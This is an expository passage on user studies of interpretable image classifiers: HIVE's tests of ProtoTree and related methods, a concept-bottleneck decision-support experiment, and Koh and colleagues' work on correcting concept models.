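In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how well people use visual explanations. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, on ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and two methods that highlight parts of the image, GradCAM and BagNet. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

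In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In another, they chose the correct class from four options, so guessing would give 25%. The last column covers bird images that the model had classified correctly:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
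| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With ProtoTree, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues also asked some participants to identify the first step they disagreed with in the path. These participants judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing.

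The second task was easier than using the full tree, which had 511 tests and overwhelmed people in a pilot. Participants saw the path up to the last two tests and only had to decide whether each test's prototype was present. We would expect their score of 33.8% if they got each test right about 58% of the time.

Participants got 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree right, so the tree structure was not the main obstacle. But they could not judge the tests, as their ratings of how similar the patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores.

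*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these studies for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which produces unreliable answers, and for hiding the similarity scores that the models use. The first criticism weakens the evidence from the correlation, but it applies less to the choice between "present" and "absent", where people also did badly.

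Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Asking people what they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well they decide, and the same caution applies to the trust people expressed in Neural-Backed Decision Trees.

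### Whether people make better decisions

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) measured people's decisions directly, using named concepts. The 705 participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

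Bogani and colleagues randomly gave participants one of four levels of support. The table shows how often they chose the correct class:

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

On both tasks, people did significantly better with concepts than with no support, but their performance did not differ significantly between seeing the concepts and seeing only the prediction. The model alone was right on 80% of the items, so people with the fullest support beat it by only about three percentage points.

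The concepts did help with some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, 68% of answers were correct with fixed concepts, compared with 55% with the prediction alone. There was no significant difference for the birds.

When people used the editing feature, they used it sensibly. On the bird task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. They were correct on 88% of the items where they changed a concept and 79% of the items where they didn't. On the email task, where the concepts are more subjective, changing them made no difference to accuracy.

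About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining participants may have been more motivated, although excluding the same kind of people from the email study brought no comparable gain.

The last step of their model was a weighted sum of the six concepts, not a tree. The study therefore supports giving people clear features they can correct, but it doesn't show whether arranging those features in a tree would help more.

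### Correcting a partly opaque model

A defender of tree heads can reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Even if nobody understands the extractor, a readable last step shows where to look for a mistake and lets a person correct it. ProtoTree's green-leaf test, for example, exposed a fault in the training photographs that an accuracy score would not have revealed. Leaks can be informative too. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if graded concepts predict the class much better than yes-or-no ones, experts should look for missing concepts or refine the existing ones.

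The experiments by Koh and colleagues support the case for correction, but only under some conditions. Supplying true concept values reduced their models' errors on X-rays. But in a jointly trained model that gave too little weight to the concept labels, the features no longer matched their names well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. Correction worked best in the independent scheme, and a CART tree grown on the true concept labels would have the same advantage.

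Training on named concepts can also reduce a model's dependence on backgrounds without eliminating it. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. Because several species share each concept, each concept appeared against several backgrounds during training. The concept models misclassified 48.2% to 49.6% of the test images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network.

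These corrections came from a simulation that always supplied the recorded concept values, but real users make mistakes and often don't intervene. A tree could give them less to check, because a path through an ideal tree contains at most eight tests, while a user of a one-layer head for birds might have to check all 112 attributes.

To correct a feature, the user must also know what value to enter. Koh and colleagues built bird models that passed unbounded scores to the head instead of yes-or-no answers, so to enter "present" or "absent" they had to use unusually high or low scores from the training data. When they limited the scores to probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A four-bit feature has a similar problem, because a person who can see a red crown can't tell whether to enter level 11 or 14. With a one-bit feature, the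 person only has to switch it on.
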